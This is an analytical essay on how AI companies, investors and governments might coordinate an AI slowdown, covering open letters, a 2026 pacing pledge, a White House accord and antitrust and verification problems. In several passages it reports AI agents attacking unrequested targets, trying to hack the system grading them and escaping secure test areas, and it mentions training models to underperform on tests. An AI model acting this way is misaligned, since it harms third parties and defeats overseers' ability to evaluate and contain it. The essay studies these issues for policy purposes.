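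Endorsing a limit that is unlikely to pass costs a company little. If its support raised the chance of a tax that would cost it $1 billion from 1% to 2%, the company would lose $10 million on average. That is a good bargain if the endorsement also helps defeat a rule that would cost it $100 million and had an even chance of passing. A campaigner who wins such an endorsement should check what the company's lobbyists are saying about bills that might become law this year.

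DuPont also had an ulterior motive, but this didn't matter much, because it backed a limit strict enough to constrain producers while governments were preparing to negotiate one. A company's sincerity matters less than whether it would still be better off if it got what it asked for.

### The banks that left

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was a UN-backed group whose members promised to cut the emissions from their lending and investments to net zero by 2050. It began in 2021 and had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

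Major banks started leaving the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in late 2024. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap left by closure* (2025) attributes this to fear of antitrust lawsuits, which punish companies for colluding instead of competing, and reports that departures accelerated after Donald Trump returned to office. Some American politicians had alleged that membership alone broke the law. The alliance loosened its requirements to try to keep its members. On 3 October 2025, however, it announced that the remaining members had voted to close it, as Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reported. A similar group for asset managers had suspended its activities earlier that year, shortly after BlackRock, the largest of them, left (ESG Dive, 2025).

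The alliance's incentives were the reverse of the Montreal Protocol's. Banks that stayed out lost nothing and could lend to the oil companies that members turned away, while members risked lawsuits and the anger of the US government. Each departure also left fewer members to share the blame. A bank's power depends on the support of its shareholders, clients and regulators. Joining in 2021 pleased most of them, but by 2025 membership annoyed some of the most powerful.

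A government can protect companies from antitrust liability by imposing a limit or by explicitly allowing them to agree on one. AI companies, which already face an antitrust suit, would run a similar risk if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

### Four conditions, and how frontier AI scores

| | CFCs | Oil and a carbon tax | The banks' alliance | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a substitute to sell? | Yes, at a higher price | Yes, but oil companies had no special lead in it | Yes, other lending | No safe one |
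| How many producers? | Fewer than six large ones | Many, some of them owned by governments | Nearly 150 members, with others outside | A few, in rival countries |
| How big is the loss? | Small, for a barely profitable product | Potentially most of the business | Some clients, and a risk of lawsuits | Enormous for some companies, smaller for others |
| What is the penalty for staying out? | Loss of trade with members | None | None, and a penalty for staying in | None so far |

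The CFC case differs from the two climate cases in too many ways for this table to show which condition matters most. ICI's history offers a little more evidence. The company could develop substitutes from the start, but it faced no prospect of strict rules in Britain and resisted a treaty until the late 1980s. By 1990, limits were in force and ICI saw a commercial opportunity in tightening them. This suggests that a substitute helps mainly when companies expect regulation anyway.

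Few firms develop frontier AI, so governments would not have many to watch. But some of these firms are American and others Chinese, whereas the largest CFC producers were mostly in countries that were already allies.

The lack of a safe substitute is a much bigger problem. Investors in AI companies are mostly paying for the prospect of far more capable AI that can do much more of the world's work. That same growth in capability makes the technology dangerous, so AI has no equivalent of a refrigerant that cools just as well without harming the ozone layer. Companies might keep much of their present income by selling existing models, but investors would not get the growth they paid for.

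A reliable method of controlling very powerful AI would be a real substitute, and the company that owned it would have good reason to want a law requiring its rivals to use such a method. No company has one yet. Any company that claims to have one will have a strong motive to overstate how safe it is, as DuPont had with its ozone-depleting substitutes.

The size of the loss varies more than the table can show. For DuPont, CFCs were one business among many. Google could likewise stop training more powerful models and still have its search and advertising businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic have little else to sell. Some of their investors may still accept a large financial loss because they fear for their own lives, a motive that DuPont's directors hardly had.

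Governments could create penalties for staying out of an agreement, though none exist yet. Training frontier models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, so the countries that make the chips could refuse to sell them to anyone outside the agreement, much as the Montreal Protocol cut outsiders off from trade in CFCs. This would work well on most countries but less well on China, because the United States has restricted its access to the best chips for years and it has little left to lose from such a threat. Offering to relax those restrictions might work as an incentive, like Montreal's payments to poorer countries, but it would be dangerous if China then broke the agreement.

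Ozone was also an easier problem for governments. The United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had, whereas a government that stopped its own AI companies while a rival carried on might gain very little safety. So although the Montreal Protocol is a good model for holding a coalition together, a coalition to limit AI will probably be harder to start.

Campaigners could repeat the threat of domestic rules more easily than any other part of DuPont's story. An American AI company that expects strict national limits has a reason to want the same limits on its foreign competitors, so a credible national bill may do more to win its support for a treaty than any argument about the treaty. But Exxon also faced the prospect of national rules in 2009. With no replacement for oil that it wanted to sell, it endorsed a different policy that had little chance of passing.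 Companies that sell only AI look more like Exxon than DuPont, both in their lack of substitutes and in how much they stand to lose. Their most likely response is to warmly support international limits in general while quietly lobbying against the particular bill under consideration.

Maxwell and Briscoe recommend looking for "coalitions of the green and the greedy", since a limit rarely hurts every company in an industry equally. In AI, a cap on training more powerful models would suit businesses that build products on existing models and fear that the next generation will make those products worthless. Companies that test and monitor AI systems would also gain customers. All of these companies could tell legislators that a limit would not ruin the whole industry, and they would have a financial reason to keep saying so, though none has the standing DuPont had as the largest producer of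 CFCs.

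## Turning private worry into a public stand

A company head or investor who leaves a briefing worried about AI still has good reasons to say nothing in public. They can lose deals, friends and official favour by speaking up, and they may think hardly anyone they know would agree. If enough people reason like this, the industry can look calm even when many people in it are frightened.

### Why people who share a fear keep quiet

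The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a view that differs from the one you hold. In Kuran's (1989) model, set out in *Sparks and prairie fires*, a person deciding what to say weighs their reputation, which depends on how many others openly agree, against the discomfort of pretending. Suppose an investor privately wants limits on AI and would gain 3 points in peace of mind by saying so. If only a few peers have said the same, the investor would lose 8 points in reputation, so they stay quiet. If half of their peers have, they would lose only 2, so they speak up, even though their private view hasn't changed.

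Kuran wanted to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone. In a September 1977 study, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but 16 months later he had fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, had told close associates that the Shah would probably survive.

Campaigners can take too much comfort from this, because silence may also mean that people don't care. An anonymous survey is a cheap way to find out. Kuran's model fits ordinary citizens better than elites, since he assumes that one person's stand has almost no effect on the outcome. The head of a large AI company knows that their words might influence a government, which gives them an extra reason to speak but also gives opponents more reason to punish them for it.

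Private briefings can't solve this problem alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who each arrive at a class knowing that the teacher will be late. Each may think they are the only one who knows. Once somebody says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Twenty investors who have each had an excellent private briefing are in the same position as the students before anyone speaks.

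When people want to act only if others do, it matters whether each knows what the others know. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) imagines two colleagues separated on a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement invites them both for a drink, and each wants to get off only if the other does. Both may hear the invitation and still stay on, because neither can tell whether the other heard.

Some evidence suggests that publicity has an effect of its own. *Elevating Common Knowledge* (Chwe, 2015) describes an experiment by Eric Arias with a radio-style soap opera against domestic violence in a Mexican village. Hearing it at home had no significant effect on people's attitudes, but hearing it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting did, though the experiment covered only one village. Chwe also cites footbinding in China, which lasted over 1,000 years and then collapsed within a generation.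 Families publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so a family could stop without ruining its daughter's chances of marriage.

### A crowd of 100 people

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on one person. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), a person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0, another 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

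If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person whose threshold is 1, the first person breaks a window, nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter points out that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

In general, the number of people acting in each round equals the number whose thresholds are no higher than the previous round's total. The process stops when the total stops changing. The same sensitivity appears when thresholds follow a bell curve. With an average threshold of 25, increasing the standard deviation from 12 to 13 raises the number who end up acting from about 4 people in 100 to nearly all of them.

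A short list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that few people agree. The model fits ControlAI's experience in the UK Parliament, where the first ten supporters were the hardest to get, and the behavior of the American legislators who copied their officemates. But nobody can measure thresholds reliably before people act. Slee (2012) notes in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* that cascade models like Granovetter's were prominent in the debate over the Arab Spring. It is easy to find a set of thresholds that fits an uprising once it has happened. The model is more useful for designing a campaign than for predicting whether it will work.

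### Making it easier to go first

Recruiting a respected person first can fill a gap like the one in Granovetter's second crowd. Suppose the first person to act is so respected that the others count them as two people. Both people with a threshold of 2 now join, which brings in those with thresholds of 3 and 4, and so on until the whole crowd has joined.

Organisers can also make sure nobody has to be first in public. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, personally approached researchers and people in industry before it published its March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. According to *Why They're Worried* (2023), hundreds had signed weeks before the letter appeared.

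Short wording gives people less to object to. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who organised the extinction statement of May 2023, kept it to one sentence to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* calls it a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. One stated aim of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. The preamble to the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* uses the same phrase.

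Signatories' names matter because an investor may care more about whether a particular rival has signed than about how many others have. In 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their companies to keep refusing US military demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes the letter on the government's attempt to divide the companies: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

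Publicity can also hurt a campaign. Publishing a statement with a dozen obscure names makes it common knowledge that support is weak, so organisers should wait to publish until enough well-known people have signed.

### A conditional pledge for AI investors

A conditional pledge binds its signers only if enough others sign too. Chwe describes Callisto, a reporting system for sexual assault that works on this principle. A survivor can upload evidence that goes to the authorities only if somebody else reports the same attacker. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes several schemes for AI developers, including one in which they agree in advance to pause together under certain conditions.

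A pledge for investors might work like this:

1. Each investor gives a law firm a signed statement supporting a specific limit, such as a cap on training more powerful models that covers American and Chinese companies and allows inspections.
2. If at least a set number of people from an agreed list of 20 sign within six months, the firm publishes all the names on the same day. Otherwise it destroys the forms.
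3. Within a month of publication, each signatory tells the heads of the AI companies they have invested in that they would back them in accepting the limit.

Suppose that 2 of the 20 would speak out if at least 3 others did, 8 would do so if at least 7 others did, and 6 if at least 11 others did. The remaining 4 would never sign. An ordinary open letter gets no signatures at all, because nobody will go first. The pledge does much better if the organisers choose the right number:

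| Signatures needed | Investors willing to sign | Names published |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 16 | 16 |
| 17 | 16 | 0 |

If the pledge takes effect at 11 signatures, the 6 most cautious investors refuse because it guarantees that only 10 others will join them, and the pledge fails without them. Since the organisers can't know this in advance, they could instead let each investor write down how many others they need, and have the law firm publish the largest group in which everyone has the number they need. This finds the 16 without guesswork. In Granovetter's second crowd, where only one person acted, it would include all 100 people.

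The pledge removes the fear of standing alone, but it does less about free-riding. Suppose five investors are deciding whether to fund frontier AI and, like the five rival companies in the earlier example, each loses 10 by holding back and adds 4 to everyone's safety. If the pledge needs all five, each gets 10 if everyone signs and nothing if anyone refuses. If it needs only four and four sign, those four get 6 each and the fifth gets 16, so everyone would prefer to be the fifth. Requiring all five avoids this but gives each investor a veto.

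Asking investors to support a legal limit is therefore better than asking them to stop funding AI companies. A law would bind the investors' companies whether or not the investors had signed, so refusing to sign would gain them little. Joint lobbying also carries less antitrust risk than a joint promise to withhold money.

### Six public statements about AI

Hundreds of thousands of people have read the main statements on AI risk, but the requests in them differ greatly. EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*, HOLO, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* and Willison (2026) give signature counts for four of the statements.

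| Statement | What it asked for | Who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 30,000 people, including Elon Musk | A huge public debate, but no pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | That reducing the risk of extinction be a global priority | Over 350 executives, researchers and engineers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | A response from the British prime minister and worldwide coverage |
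| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition until scientists broadly agree superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports it | Over 50,000 people within weeks | Later statements repeated the demand |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles, from off-switches to criminal penalties for some executives | Unions, religious groups, campaigners and public figures | Its organisers published a favourable poll |
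| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
| Team Human, autumn 2026 | A global slowdown through international agreements | Online creators and members of the public | A plan to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels |

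The superintelligence statement gained signatures quickly. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 at its launch, and the Future of Life Institute reported over 15,000 the same day. The signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Both also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did the American Federation of Teachers and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. No frontier AI company appears among the organisations that endorsed the declaration.

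Pacing the Frontier has a much narrower set of signatories. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 on the first day. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Meta's executives had been absent from the *Statement on AI Extinction* three years earlier. According to figures Mowshowitz quotes, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough.

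Team Human's strength is its reach. Its creators have over 300 million subscribers in total, and the engineer and video maker Mark Rober alone has 83 million, according to Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*. The total double-counts people who follow more than one of the channels, and subscribing to a channel about machines doesn't mean someone supports a treaty. But creators can reach people whom campaigners can't. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on ControlAI's own channel had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million.

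### Breadth and content

Statements with more content usually get fewer signatures, or get them from less powerful people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, criticised Pacing the Frontier clause by clause for understating the danger. Pacing the Frontier opens by saying that AI could create a better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, somebody would close it immediately. He wanted the text to mention an option to stop, and objected to the vaguer word "pace". Mowshowitz agreed that "stop" would have been more honest, but thought many signatories would not have signed a text that used it.

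Mowshowitz is probably right about the signatures, though the vague wording makes them harder to interpret. One OpenAI signatory, Leo Gao, thinks survival depends on coordinating a slowdown. A colleague who signed under the name viemccoy is "not in favor of stopping". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The list is good evidence that the signatories want the option of a slowdown, but not of how many would support using it.

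Even when a statement is blunt, its signatories can disagree about what it calls for. One signatory of the superintelligence statement wrote in Asia Times that it was an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Russell's comment appears in the organisers' announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

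The Pro-Human Declaration broadened its appeal by adding demands that matter to parents, unions, churches and privacy campaigners. A legislator could sincerely support it, work hard on labelling chatbots, and never do anything about frontier AI. Team Human's text is much more focused, but its supporters' reasons vary. One creator signed because AI models had hacked a real company, and another signed to protect the environment. Clean power for data centres might satisfy the second creator without slowing AI at all.

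A statement should at least tell a sympathetic official what to do next. By this standard the pause letter was clear, but it put its main request to companies that each had a strong reason not to stop alone. The extinction statement gave no instructions, although it made the subject more respectable. Pacing the Frontier makes a modest request that the US government could grant, and even people who want a ban would need the tools it asks for. The investor pledge goes further by naming the limit itself, so some people would decline to sign it.

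### What signing has changed

The best-documented reactions followed the extinction statement. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared it and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". A US federal research plan had called for work on existential risk a week before the statement, so the statement can't have caused it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* cited the plan as a sign of change in Washington, where a White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI a few months earlier. The statement's effect is easier to trace at ControlAI, which still opens its briefings with the list of signatories.

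Events moved faster after Pacing the Frontier. In a letter dated 4 September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier companies to work together to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). By mid-September, the heads of all four leading AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown, according to Team Human.

The signatures may have had little to do with this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists earlier events. Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June. A week before the petition appeared, OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which Altman said was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The state lawmakers also said they were alarmed by AI agents hacking companies. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to write the petition, so it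 was hardly a staff revolt.

Experiments on related questions are discouraging. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* found no meaningful difference in support for climate action between people who were told about the scientific consensus and people who weren't. It reanalysed data from a well-known study that had reported an increase in support. An experiment described in Scimex's *Scientists protesting for the climate don't change much, study suggests* found that scientists joining protests didn't reduce public support for offshore drilling, though it didn't harm their credibility either. Both studies tested the public, and a statement might affect officials differently because it gives them political cover for something they already want to do. A reader of Mowshowitz's article who sometimes talks to policymakers said such letters are useful for this reason.

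Another reader was sceptical, arguing that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management. The reader's example was the letter that helped bring Altman back to OpenAI, in which most of the staff threatened to leave. Pacing the Frontier had the support of about 4% of employees at the three largest companies on its first day, and those employees made no threats.

The main reason to worry that signing replaces action is that some signatories went on developing the technology. Musk signed the pause letter and announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months later. The heads of three leading companies signed the extinction statement and carried on building more powerful models. They may still have been sincere. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, a signatory's reply to accusations of hype and self-interest, O'Callahan (2026) says that everyone he knows on the list meant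 what they signed. But sincere people can also feel that they have done their part by signing.

A campaigner can guard against this by asking each signatory to do something harder within a week or two of publication, while journalists are still calling. An investor could ring a company head, and an employee could agree to testify to legislators about what a workable limit would need. It helps to agree on this step before publication, because signatories have less reason to return a campaigner's calls once their names are in the newspapers.

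## Turning agreement among rivals into limits that hold

On 12 September 2026, the heads of four rival AI companies, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, said publicly that the industry should slow down. Katja Grace named these same four when asking whether company heads are as stuck as people assume. Most of the persuasion described in earlier sections aims to get such people to take a public stand. By early December, their statements had not led to a limit on anyone's pace.

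### From a blog post to an agreement

Anthropic moved first, with a blog post on 4 June by Marina Favaro, its head of internal research, and Jack Clark, its head of policy. They warned that AI systems were approaching recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help. According to SiliconANGLE, they proposed a global agreement to temporarily pause or slow the development of new frontier models. Their wording was more cautious than a call to stop: they wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause". In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, the blogger manton (2026) found that sentence hard to take seriously from a company with billions of dollars coming in.

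Anthropic also promised to bring together governments, researchers and rival companies in the following months to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was practical, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. One of the critics, Giansiracusa, thought AI writing more of Anthropic's code showed only that the technology was useful.

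OpenAI was asking instead for federal rules on frontier AI. It published a blueprint for them on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Altman began to talk about pace only in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI paused its own training. "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," he said on a podcast, so that society had time to "harden" against what the new models could do (Axios). In August the White House and the main companies agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described the framework as an attempt to end confusion about the rules.

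The September agreement started with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

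Amodei had not supported the pause letter of 2023. He thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, and compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
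2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately because that step needed nobody else's consent. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep building models but take long enough over each one to make it safe.

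Altman, Musk and Hassabis each replied in agreement that day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. The quick replies were encouraging, but they left no time to negotiate a rate, a starting date or a way to settle disputes.

### A rejection, a lawsuit and an accord

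The US government did not take up the idea. On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies made an illegal deal, largely on 12 September, to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, leaving subscribers with less for their money. They want to represent every other paying subscriber in the country. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could "kill us all" if profit-making companies controlled safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust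 laws* (2026).

Altman and Amodei also urged world leaders to cooperate on governing AI. What they got from their own president was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. (The title uses Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out.)

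Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company can improve its models.

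Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote as though the job was done (Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

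The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force. Under the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

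### What would count as a slowdown

Whether a company has slowed down can depend on the measure used, so anyone who wants to hold the four company heads to their word has to choose the measure first.

| Measure | How a company could satisfy it without really slowing down |
|---|---|
| Time between public releases | Keep building stronger models and use them only inside the company |
| Computing power used in the largest training runs | Get more from the same computing power with better methods |
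| Share of AI research done by AI | Define "research" narrowly |
| How fast its best internal models improve on outsiders' tests | Hide a model from the testers, or train it to underperform |

Counting releases is the easiest measure but the least useful, because an unreleased model can still help build the next one, which is the process Amodei said he was worried about. The last of the four measures is the best because it tracks ability directly and covers unreleased models, but it works only if the evaluators can see everything the company has.

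The effect of a slowdown also depends on the pace it is measured from. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If an agreement cut that pace by 30%, the models would still improve about 1.4 times as fast as in the earlier period. A company head could honestly announce a large slowdown while AI advanced faster than when people first called for one.

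As a reasonable minimum, evaluators with access to internal models would need to find, over several months, that the leading companies' best systems were improving more slowly than in summer 2026. The companies would also need to have chosen to slow down, since a company that slows down because it has run out of chips or ideas has not kept a promise.

### What the companies have done since

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). That keeps the part of its promise that was easiest to check. The accord's other signatories have made a weaker promise, to have an auditor assess whether their controls work, and had until the end of December to hire one.

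METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on the company's internal data, giving outsiders important information about its research. The research was still speeding up compared with the previous year, even though the company's head had proposed a slowdown. Most of the acceleration was probably due to AI helping with the research. The estimate does not show that pacing failed, because October was only a few weeks after the essay and a large company can't change its research plans that quickly.

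The record on releases is mixed. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short in safety tests. Fortune reported the same week that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped another secure test area. OpenAI accepted these setbacks without waiting for its rivals. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and Anthropic released two new versions of Claude on 9 November. OpenAI seems to have been responding to particular failures more than keeping to an agreed pace.

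On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought training should stop, while others thought the problems were fixable. Staff were also debating whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The report relies on insiders' accounts, so it is hard to know how common these fears are. If it is broadly right, a growing gap between public and internal models would make the companies' progress look slower from outside than it is.

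### The antitrust problem

The firms in Olson's example would all profit if their industry produced less, but antitrust law exists to stop them from agreeing to do that. When competitors agree to restrict output, American courts treat the agreement as illegal per se, meaning they condemn it without asking whether it also did some good. An essay on the legal site Lawfare warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause the same way, and the companies could not then defend it by arguing that it saved lives.

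How much danger a company is in depends on what it has agreed to. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers hear about the result and pause similar models. Researchers then investigate and reduce the danger, and work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to organise this:

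- each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure
- the companies agree in advance to pause under certain conditions
- the companies use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails
- the law requires companies to test their models and pause if they find dangerous abilities

Competitors who separately reach the same decision have not broken antitrust law, so public pressure is the legally safest of the voluntary approaches. But it also gives companies the least assurance that their rivals will pause too. An advance agreement gives more assurance but carries a greater risk of a lawsuit. A legal requirement mostly avoids the antitrust problem because the companies are obeying a law, not making a deal with each other.

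This puts the companies in the September suit in an odd position. Their best defence may be that nobody agreed to anything specific on 12 September, only that slowing down would be a good idea. Sceptics of the agreement have been saying the same thing, and it could well be true.

Amodei foresaw the difficulty and suggested in the September essay that the government could mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. A second Lawfare essay proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) publish guidance saying that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, a test that weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. The agencies could do this without Congress. The FTC's chairman, who has the authority to help, is also one of the two officials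 Trump named to lead the task force on AI (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*).

Guidance shows companies how the government is likely to act, but courts don't have to follow it and it doesn't stop customers from suing. This is a serious gap because the September plaintiffs are customers, and a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the damages. Only Congress can fully close it, by writing a safe harbour, which is a legal protection for companies that stay within stated conditions. The state lawmakers' letter of 4 September, which the New York State Assembly posted online, offers no such protection.

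A safe harbour should be narrow. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, looks for ways to permit joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources "without abandoning core competition principles". The subscribers' complaint has some merit, because companies that are free to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily move on to discussing prices. A sensible law would probably let them agree on tests, thresholds and limits on training, with an official present, and leave everything else as it is.

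### Checking that rivals comply

Suppose four companies have each agreed to a limit, and each is 90% likely to keep to it. The chance that all four do is about 66% (0.9⁴). A company that will comply only if the other three do faces a 27% chance that at least one of them won't (1 − 0.9³), and may decide to cheat first. If inspections raise each company's reliability to 98%, the chance that all four comply rises to 92%.

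Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Bank supervisors, however, work for the government, can see confidential files and have legal powers. Anthropic invited its evaluators and could presumably ask them to leave. The auditors under the White House accord will be weaker still, because each company chooses its own and asks it to examine safety controls, but not to measure pace.

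Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version of METR's assessment, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may be true, since the best evidence that a company is advancing quickly is often a description of how it does so. But without that evidence, readers at OpenAI or Google have to take METR's word for a rival's pace.

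One solution is a single inspection body that could examine everything at all the companies but tell each of them only whether the others were within the limit. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they confirm a count of warheads without learning how to build one. The companies would all have to trust the same inspectors, and a government would probably have to appoint them.

Somebody must also decide what happens when a company fails to comply. Under the accord, an auditor's report of a breach goes to a committee of the company's own board. The task force has told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the warning came with no stated penalty.

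### Rivals outside the agreement

The heads of Meta and the Chinese AI companies were not among the four who spoke up on 12 September. Their absence matters because of how the gains and losses fall in the first section's invented example. It has five companies, and each one that holds back loses 10 but makes all five safer by an amount worth 4 each. If only two hold back, each of them gains 8 and loses 10, leaving it 2 worse off than if nobody had held back. If three do, each gains 12 and loses 10, leaving it 2 better off, while the other two gain 12 and lose nothing.

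A minimum participation clause deals with the first of these problems by delaying a limit until enough of the main rivals have accepted it, so nobody risks being one of only two bound by it. The clause doesn't reduce the advantage that outsiders have. For that, an agreement needs something like the trade ban that Barrett credits in the Montreal Protocol.

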